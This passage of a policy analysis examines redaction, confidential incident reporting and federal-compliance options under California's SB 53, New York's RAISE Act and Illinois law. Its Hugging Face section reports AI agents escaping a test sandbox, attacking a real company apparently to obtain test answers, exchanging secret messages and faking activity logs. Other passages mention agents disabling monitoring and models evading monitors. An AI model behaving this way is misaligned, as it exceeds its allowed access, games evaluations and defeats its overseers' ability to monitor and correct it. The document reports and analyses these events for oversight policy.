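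Neither law requires a developer to consult a federal agency before publishing or gives an agency time to object, so federal advice on redactions depends on the developer asking for it. A company's cryptographers can recognize a flaw in a widely used system, but they may not know that a foreign laboratory lacks only one step in making a particular weapon. A detail that looks harmless to the company could be that step. A company that wants advice has to get it before the planned release date, postpone the release or redact more than it needs to.

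Redacting documents one at a time also does little to limit what an adversary can learn by combining them. One company's framework might describe how it protects unreleased weights, another's might name the tests that company considers most informative, and a series of transparency reports might show which company's models are improving fastest at biology. Each fact could be safe to publish alone, but a foreign intelligence service can collect and compare every developer's documents, while each developer judges only its own.

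Some exposure is unavoidable, because even a carefully edited summary shows which models have crossed a danger threshold. The added exposure is probably small, since the major developers already published so much voluntarily. It would be largest for a company that had published little.

If a developer had assessed catastrophic risk from internally using an unreleased model like the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses, that model might also appear in the internal-use summary the developer sends to Cal OES. The redaction clause would not cover that summary.

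### Whether companies can hide too much

Many people who study AI risk worry instead that the public sees too little. Ajeya Cotra argues this from her experience investigating AI companies at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views rather than trust the investigators' judgment.

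Cotra also argues that publication would help the companies learn from one another. They find it hard, socially and legally, to share safety methods with competitors in private, so their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports, which are rarely detailed enough to be much use. Cotra accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property, but her argument still conflicts with the trade-secret ground for redaction in both laws, because the details a rival would need to copy a safety method may be the ones a company considers commercially valuable.

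METR's work in 2026 gives the best evidence of what redactions can hide. Much of it concerns the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the scope of redactions in a section on changes to the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These redactions were not necessarily made under SB 53, but they raise the same problem of trust. System cards are harder to judge from outside because a company can leave a great deal out of a summary without leaving a visible gap.

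*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the internal version of its August report. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, though mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

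This is a serious problem for a law that relies on published documents, because someone who read only the public report would have gotten too favorable a view of a safeguard. It is one case, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Withholding the examples may have been justified, since a detailed account of how models evade monitoring could help an attacker. But even a justified redaction can give the public the wrong impression, and in this case people found out only because Anthropic had let outsiders read the internal version. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did not. Neither California nor New York requires developers to allow such a review.

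A second METR project, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and was more heavily redacted. The public version of the August report had described the effect as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It published its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

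Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Under SB 53, a company could make the same argument under the trade-secret ground without mentioning national security. The speed of a company's research is not in itself a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a misleading figure for that speed might escape the law's ban on misleading statements unless it also misrepresented how the company manages such a risk or whether it follows its framework.

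METR has reduced the problem by negotiating for the right to describe what it cannot publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the November project, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it had access to five passages missing from the public version.

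A statement of this kind is more useful to readers than the description SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Under those laws, the company that removed the material also writes the description, and it does not have to say whether the missing passage would change a reader's conclusions. An outside evaluator has less reason to play down a redaction, although METR's arrangements depended on companies agreeing to them.

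The two criticisms of the clause mostly concern different grounds for redaction. The criticism that publication exposes too much is about weapons, cyberattacks and stolen model weights, and a legislature could address these risks through the public safety, cybersecurity and national security grounds. The criticism that redaction hides too much applies most strongly to the trade-secret ground, which protects companies from competitors. California or New York could narrow that ground without helping foreign governments much, for instance by requiring developers to publish any result that bears on whether a model crossed a danger threshold. The grounds still overlap somewhat, because a method for speeding up AI research is both a trade secret and something a rival country would want.

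Giving state officials every unredacted document would satisfy some critics who want more openness, but it would also create the store of secrets that worries opponents of broader disclosure. Illinois's approach avoids most of that problem because the auditor works under the developer's security rules and the state receives a redacted report. However, it requires both the public and the state to trust an auditor whom the developer chooses and presumably pays.

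## Confidential reports to state offices

The right to redact covers only published documents, so secrets in critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries are safe only if the developer leaves them out or the state office protects them.

### What an incident report contains

A developer reporting a critical safety incident must give the state four items:

- the date of the incident;
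- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The California Legislature's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which is the RAISE Act's reporting section, list the same four items. A developer could cover all four in a paragraph. It does not have to explain the cause, attach logs, name the victims or describe how it will prevent a repeat. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but neither law requires one. SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES demand further details, while the New York office could probably use its rule-making power to ask for longer reports.

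Members of the public can report incidents too. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital's staff could tell the state without waiting for the developer to do so. Officials must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

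Suppose a developer notices on Monday, 1 March 2027 that one of its models has been altering monitoring logs. By Wednesday its security team has good reason to think this is a critical safety incident, and on 10 March a full investigation confirms it. The New York report is due on Saturday, 6 March. California's 15-day deadline is less certain because SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It would fall on 18 March if counted from that Wednesday, and on 25 March if counted from the end of the investigation. New York's wording gives a company much less reason to investigate slowly.

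Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority could be the FBI, so a developer can report an emergency involving a weapon or a foreign government to federal officials without going through a state office.

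The 24-hour rule has a serious gap, though, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If terrorists stole a model's weights and planned to use them the next day, neither law would require the developer to warn anyone, because the theft would not yet have hurt anybody. A responsible company would still call the FBI.

### Internal-use summaries

Large developers' internal-use summaries are the states' only routine source of information about models that the public has never used. A developer might disclose in a summary that an unreleased model had crossed the company's danger threshold for cyberattacks, that engineers were using it to write code, and that the company had limited the model's internet access, all of which would interest a foreign intelligence service.

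Neither law specifies how long a summary must be or what it must contain. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company whose duty to report depends on doing a risk assessment has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law sets minimum requirements. A large developer must follow the commitments in its frontier AI framework about assessing risks from internal use, which provides a partial check, but those commitments can be modest.

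### The offices that receive the reports

California chose its emergency agency, Cal OES, which also has a homeland security division, to receive reports. Developers and the public file them through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page links to the portal and is listed under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) describes the center as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence.

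New York initially made a similar choice, sending incident reports to its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amended act instead sends them to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies.

This looks like a step backward to anyone who thinks states lack the expertise to deal with catastrophic risk. A homeland security division plans for terrorism and disasters and works with federal agencies that do the same, while a financial regulator has little reason to employ people who understand pathogens. But the Department of Financial Services is used to supervising large, secretive companies. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period as in the RAISE Act. The department is probably better prepared to enforce a filing deadline than to interpret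 a report about a biological weapon. The New York office can pass such a report to the homeland security division, but the reporting section doesn't require it to.

### Who can read the reports

California and New York protect the reports in broadly similar ways, but they differ on what information officials can share and how carefully officials must consider whether to share it.

| Rule | California | New York |
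|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt | The same, and the exemption covers copies sent to other government bodies |
| Staff access | Only staff with a specific need to know may see internal-use summaries | Only authorized staff may see internal-use summaries |
| Reports that the sharing clause covers | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
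| Who may receive them | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| National-security risks of sharing | Officials "shall strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them |
| First annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Because the reports are exempt from public-records law, a journalist or a rival company cannot get them through a records request. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access, and SB 53's justification is that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. California's exemption may not protect every copy, because it refers only to the California Public Records Act, and a separate statute governs access to the Legislature's own records. A report that Cal OES sent to legislators would therefore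 need some other protection.

Both laws limit which staff can see internal-use summaries, but neither does so for incident reports. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because a report explaining how someone stole a model's weights and caused a death could be as useful to an attacker as a summary of the developer's own risk assessment. Cal OES and the New York office can still restrict access to incident reports by policy, and the portal page promises confidentiality for both kinds of filing. Incident reports are also likely to be short, which limits the damage if the wrong person reads one.

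California's standard for protecting internal-use summaries is stricter than New York's. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit who can see them and prevent unauthorized access, while the New York office must take "all reasonable precautions". Neither reporting section requires encryption or sets any other technical standard.

From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports start a year later and can also include suggested changes to the law and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. Both offices must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier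 developers. If Cal OES reported one incident in a year when newspapers had covered only one, readers could easily infer which company was involved.

### Sharing reports with the federal government

Both laws allow the state to pass incident reports to people with access to classified intelligence. Sharing reports this way is the best available answer to the claim that states cannot interpret reports about weapons or foreign hackers. But neither law requires the state to share reports, gives federal agencies a right to see them, names the agency that should receive them, or sets a deadline for sending them.

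California officials must "strongly consider" national-security risks before any transfer of a report, including one to the federal government. They must think about the danger of a leak but remain free to send the report, and the provision does not mention the danger of withholding it. New York's list of considerations is better balanced because it includes the severity of the incident, possible continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies, which can be reasons to share as well as to withhold. New York officials are allowed to ignore national security when they decide, which looks careless in a law about weapons of mass destruction, though it is hard to imagine that they would.

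The larger difference is that SB 53's sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission could be read as deliberate, which would bar Cal OES from sending the summaries to anyone. Cal OES could answer that the law lets it show them to personnel with a specific need to know, and does not expressly limit those personnel to its own employees. A cautious official would probably take the narrower view, since the law clearly permits sharing the other reports.

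Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of national-security information, and that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national-security matters themselves. A summary that revealed a surprising advance in an unreleased model would be much less useful if it stayed in a state agency with limited authority.

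California's approach partly answers the exposure claim, since a secret is harder to steal when fewer copies exist. But it strengthens the capability claim, because the most sensitive filings stay with officials who may not be able to interpret them. New York's opposite choice seems better on balance, because a state that collects this information should be able to show it to someone who can act on it.

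### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first major test of California's reporting duty came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. As Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off, in an environment with no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

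The law probably didn't require a report of this event, though many people assumed that a law about catastrophic AI risk would. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the kinds of critical safety incident that involve model weights and loss of control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which resembled the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

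That left deception, which developers must report only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all.

When they wrote in July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later investigation found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Falsifying logs is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring.

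The agents escaped during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena accept that the intrusion arguably fell outside the exclusion.

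The condition about increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase what could go wrong, and that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One can reasonably argue that the incident could still meet the condition, which depends on what the incident demonstrates about the risk rather than how much harm it caused. Hundreds of agents that escape, cooperate and attack a real company without instructions might well demonstrate that a much larger attack has become more likely. But SB 53 does not set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer can argue that it already knew its models were this capable.

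State officials took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow could not have considered its account of the faked logs. His opinion also isn't binding. A court would decide what the definition means if the Attorney General sued a developer for failing to report.

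OpenAI may still have told state officials about the intrusion voluntarily. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones. Mission Local's accounts of Snow's testimony and the agency's later statement do not mention a filing by OpenAI, and if one exists, the public cannot obtain it.

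A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Because those agents were working inside the company, the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. Whether OpenAI had to report this behavior would depend on whether the agents acted deceptively and how much additional risk their behavior demonstrated.

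### Whether the states will learn too little

The definition is narrow partly because legislators amended the bill to limit certain categories of incident to events that actually result in harm, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The change made the duty easier for developers to accept, but it also means that California is likely to learn of many incidents only after someone has been hurt, when the public may already know about them.

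Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, conceded there that none of the frontier companies had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even a legislator in her position could not easily tell whether developers were obeying the law or had nothing to report.

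If the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable in California, OpenAI could have met the requirement by giving the date, explaining why the incident qualified, describing it in a few sentences and confirming that it involved internal use. OpenAI's public account contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena list some of the information officials would need to judge the danger, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how quickly OpenAI noticed, whether there had been earlier warnings and whether any harm was continuing. The four required items do not reliably cover any of these. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving state agencies power to investigate and to set more detailed reporting rules, while allowing companies more time to report less urgent events.

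In the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 already covers some unreleased models, so the more important part of the proposal is that an incident of this kind could qualify without causing an injury. The change would close a gap in the law, though some critics questioned OpenAI's motives because it had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

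*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, discusses how California should implement SB 53. The title refers to an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what the companies say. The report traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which Newsom had requested before SB 53. *Trust but Verify* calls for California to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents, and it identifies the sorting of incident reports as one of the choices that will shape the state's policy for years.

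The concern about too little reporting is more serious than it first appears, because incident reports are supposed to help with verification and Cal OES cannot check a company's account against an event it never hears about. But a state that collected more information would need more staff to read it and would hold more that was worth stealing. Critics of state authority can therefore object that the current law gathers too little to be useful and that a stronger one would gather too much. These objections are consistent, but a critic who makes both should say how much information a state could usefully collect, even if the answer is none because they think the federal government has exclusive authority.

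In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Agency regulations cannot change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would still have to act to broaden the law's reporting duty.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Because SB 53 apparently did not require a report, the state used other means to get information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

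Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to Boone, Bonta regards the company's safety promises as deceptive and its conduct as a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct.

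OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

Because these claims rest on general California law, the state does not have to show that OpenAI should have filed a report with Cal OES. The Attorney General could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his case, because California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes. But he would first have to prove the violation, and the official responsible for incident reports has testified that this incident was not reportable.

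The suit is mixed evidence on the capability claim. California investigated a complicated AI incident and brought a case within four months of OpenAI's disclosure. But it relied on a subpoena and general statutes, and much of the public evidence came from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access. Those investigators had agreed to limits. According to Mission Local, they examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behavior in May, and they did not assess how well the company had responded. The state can use a subpoena to obtain evidence outside those limits that a four-item incident report cannot provide.

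### Whether the offices have the expertise

Cal OES starts out better prepared than the capability claim implies. Its homeland security division already deals with terrorism and cyberattacks, and state law makes the California Cybersecurity Integration Center responsible for coordinating information about cyber threats with federal agencies. The federal Department of Homeland Security also grants security clearances to some state officials who work on such threats. A report about hackers stealing model weights would therefore go to an agency that knows which federal officials to contact.

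An office that knows whom to call may still be unable to judge a frontier model. An expert in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) may not know whether a model's performance on a biology test is alarming. Cal OES has begun to bring in people who work on AI policy, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. That is encouraging, but one person cannot review every developer's summaries and also follow developments in cybersecurity, biology and AI research.

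The careers of Chen's colleagues also illustrate how hard it is to hire such people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the writers, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. In 2024, he and a co-author asked how California could recruit experts on government pay.

Funding is also a problem for California, because SB 53 contained no appropriation and charges developers no fee for incident reporting. Cal OES has to pay for the work from separate funds in the state budget. New York's charge on large developers should give its office a more reliable budget, but the state still has to find experts willing to take the jobs.

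New York has no experience with these reports yet because its law has not taken effect. The open registration and the Attorney General's new enforcement unit show that the state expects to use the law, but not whether anyone in the New York office will be able to recognize a dangerous finding in an internal-use summary.

The claim about the offices' capability is therefore partly right. Neither office could replace a federal laboratory or intelligence agency, but neither law requires it to. An emergency agency that receives a plain report of a stolen model can help local authorities prepare for an attack, even if it needs federal help to understand what the thieves could do with the model. The offices are much less capable when a report requires scientific judgment, and for those reports reliable access to federal experts would help more than a few additional state employees.

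### Whether the files are secure

The exposure claim is stronger for internal-use summaries than for incident reports. A short account of an event that has already caused harm may contain little that the press has not published, whereas the summaries concern models that a developer has kept from the public. Even a vague summary can reveal that a company has crossed a danger threshold and is using the model anyway, and a spy who obtained all the summaries could compare the companies.

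The more detail developers include in these reports, the more attractive a target the reports become. Since neither law prescribes the contents, a company can usually describe the risk without explaining how its safeguards work or where it stores the model weights. However, it cannot summarize the assessment without including some sensitive facts. Cal OES says on its portal page that the submission system is secure, but outsiders have little basis for judging that claim. Publishing details of the system's defenses would probably not make it more secure.

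State agencies sometimes lose control of confidential data. In 2022 the California Department of Justice accidentally exposed personal information about people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. Federal agencies have had worse breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. Sending AI reports to federal agencies instead would put them closer to the experts who could use them, but it would not guarantee that the reports stayed confidential.

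The state files still add to the risk, because an extra copy gives an intruder another place to look. New York will soon hold a second set of summaries from many of the same companies, and any federal agency that receives them will hold a third. The offices could reduce the risk by keeping the summaries on systems not connected to the internet and deleting them once they are no longer useful. Neither state's reporting section sets a deadline for deleting them.

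## Meeting the reporting duty through a federal standard

Both states will let a developer meet the state duty to report a critical safety incident by following federal reporting rules instead, if the federal government sets up a good enough system for collecting reports. California would not require a copy of the federal report. This option is the most direct response in either law to the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. It has no practical use yet, because no federal reporting standard appears to meet the states' conditions.

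### How the option works

The option is set out in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 in California and subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 in New York. The wording is nearly identical, except that New York adds a requirement to send copies.

The state office must designate a federal standard before developers can use it to meet the reporting duty. SB 53 allows Cal OES to adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and the New York office has the same power. Neither office has to use this power, so a developer can ask for a designation but has no right to one, however good the federal standard is. California agencies also normally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments for at least 45 days. Developers would therefore probably owe both a federal and a state report for some months after a federal standard took effect.

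Including guidance documents makes the option much easier to use. A federal agency can publish guidance without waiting for Congress, and guidance is usually not binding, so a state could designate a standard that is voluntary at the federal level.

A federal document must contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Neither state defines substantial equivalence. An office would presumably compare which companies must report which events, how quickly, and in what detail. It could ignore who receives the reports, because both laws accept a federal standard under which the state receives no reports. The condition about catastrophic risk rules out general reporting systems, such as those for workplace accidents, even if they cover some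 of the same events.

Once the office has designated a standard, a developer that wants to use it declares this to the office. The state then treats the developer as compliant "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and a failure to meet that standard violates state law.

Suppose Cal OES designates federal guidance that asks for incident reports within 10 days. A developer that has not declared that it will follow the guidance can report to Cal OES on day 12, within California's 15-day limit. A developer that has declared violates SB 53 if it reports to the federal agency on day 12, because its declaration made the voluntary guidance legally binding on it.

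California's penalty clause may not cover every such violation. It applies when a large developer fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires, so it would cover a missing report and probably a late one. If the federal standard also required a follow-up report on the causes, a developer that skipped it would violate the act, but the Attorney General might struggle to find a penalty that applies.

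A developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to reporting to the state. The office must revoke a designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration has weakened it, but neither law sets a schedule for checking this.

It isn't clear that many developers would use the option. A state incident report needs only four items and can fit in a paragraph, so the option would save little work. A developer that declares also becomes answerable to the state for every reporting requirement in the federal standard. The option would be more attractive if federal law already required the same reports, since the developer would have to write them anyway.

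### Why it is not a general safe harbor

Lawyers sometimes call this option a safe harbor, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets certain conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's version a "safe-harbor provision" and likens it to those of California and New York. The term could easily lead a reader to conclude that a company following a federal AI safety standard can disregard SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

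California's option to meet a federal standard covers only compliance with "this section", meaning section 22757.13. The only duties that section places on developers are to report critical safety incidents, including the 24-hour warning in an emergency. A developer that uses the option must still publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports, and is still bound by the ban on false statements, because those requirements are in section 22757.12. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer published soon after the law passed, correctly describes the option as a substitute for the state's incident reporting.

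Developers that use the federal standard must also keep sending internal-use summaries. In California, section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to set up a confidential channel for the summaries, but the duty to send them comes from section 22757.12. New York puts that duty in the same section as incident reporting, but the New York State Senate's text limits the federal option to subdivision 3, which covers only incident reporting. If the drafters had copied California's phrase "this section", developers could have stopped sending summaries too.

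The option therefore does little to address the exposure claim. The states would still collect internal-use summaries, the most sensitive filings, and California would give up only the short incident reports.

The federal route better supports the capability claim, because a federal agency that received the reports directly could compare them with classified intelligence without waiting for a state official to pass them on. But if every developer chose that route, Cal OES might receive no incident reports from developers and would have to rely on the public, whistleblowers and whatever federal officials decided to share. Its annual report to the Legislature covers only incidents it has reviewed, so that report could become nearly empty. The federal route could therefore leave Cal OES with little information about incidents, even though the agency would coordinate the state's response if a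 model caused a disaster in California.

### New York's copies and classified reports

New York avoids that problem by requiring a developer that uses the federal route to send the New York office a copy of each incident report "concurrently with" sending it to federal authorities.

The copies sent to New York could contain much more than the state's own form requires. A federal agency might ask how an intruder got in, which safeguards failed and what the model can do, and the New York office would receive all of the answers. A developer worried about exposure might prefer not to use the federal option and instead send the state its four short items. A developer that did use the option would write only one report but would still have to send it to two recipients.

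The New York text makes no exception for a federal report that contains classified information, though such reports will probably be rare. Under long-standing federal rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. A company's account of what its own model did on its own computers would not normally qualify. It might if the company was working under a defense contract, or if the report drew on intelligence that an agency had shared. The Atomic Energy Act, however, restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone creates it, including a private company. If a model helped someone design a nuclear weapon, the company could easily end up with a report that it could not lawfully send to a state financial regulator.

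New York's redaction clause wouldn't help, because it applies only to documents that a developer publishes. The developer could put the classified details in a separate annex and send New York the rest. Read literally, the statute also requires a copy of the annex if the federal standard makes the annex part of the report. But federal law prohibits giving classified material to people without clearance and overrides conflicting state duties, so a court would be very unlikely to penalize the developer for withholding the annex.

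A developer can also avoid the conflict by not using the option. It would then have to give New York only a short, plain description of the incident, which it could probably write without including secrets. This works better if the developer plans it in advance than if it decides during an emergency, when the 72 hours may already be running. New York could fix the problem by amending the clause to accept an unclassified summary whenever federal law forbids sending a full copy.

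California has no such difficulty, because it asks for no copies.

### Where the option came from

OpenAI asked California for something much broader. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the state to consider a developer compliant with its frontier-model rules if the developer signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI would have met this test almost immediately, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on evaluating its models.

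Lehane argued that the federal center and the European code had the capacity for safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national-security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent state standards, which Chinese competitors would ignore, would burden American companies.

Legislators added the federal-compliance option in the bill's final amendments in September 2025. The timing suggests that they were responding to requests like OpenAI's, but doesn't prove that its letter was the cause. The option differs from OpenAI's request in most important ways. It covers only incident reporting rather than all the state's requirements, and it excludes European rules. The state must first find that the federal standard is as strict as its own, and the developer must then meet that standard each time an incident occurs, so signing an agreement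 is not enough.

OpenAI still welcomed the law. SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) quoted the company as calling it a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

When he signed the bill, Newsom gave the option more importance than its modest scope suggests. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he told the state Senate that oversight of AI safety, particularly on national security, "involves joint work with the federal government". He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that maintained or exceeded SB 53's protections, the state would have to align its rules so that businesses did not face duplicative or conflicting requirements. He said that SB 53 "fulfills this obligation" by creating a compliance pathway for incident reporting.

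SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal standard in place of California's only for incident reporting. If Congress required companies to publish safety frameworks, Cal OES would have no power under SB 53 to accept a federal framework instead of California's. Newsom seems to have recognized this, since he encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards and make any changes needed, while keeping the law's "high bar".

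The message is evidence of how California's governor saw the division of authority. He accepted that the federal government has a role in this area and might one day set the main rules, which is the federal-primacy view.

State laws have deferred to federal notification rules before. California's data-breach law, for example, accepts a health-care company's breach notice if the notice's contents meet a particular federal requirement. The Legislature could name that requirement in the statute because it already existed. No such federal requirement existed for frontier AI, so SB 53's drafters set conditions that a federal standard must meet and left the choice of standard to Cal OES.

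### Illinois's broader version

Illinois came closer to what OpenAI had requested. Lawmakers there had two models to consider. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met those publishing requirements by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety rules or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

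S.B. 315, which Illinois enacted in July, follows California's design with several changes. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* is titled "Interoperability".

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a federal standard | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory, on the agency's website |
| Independent audits in the federal standard | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
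| State duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Duties under the whole act |
| Copies of federal reports for the state | No | Yes | No |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | The office must revoke the designation | The office must revoke the designation | The agency must update its guidance |

Illinois's emergency management agency "shall designate" at least one qualifying federal standard. Unlike Cal OES, it could not decline to do so once such a standard exists. Designating a standard on a website should also be quicker than adopting a regulation.

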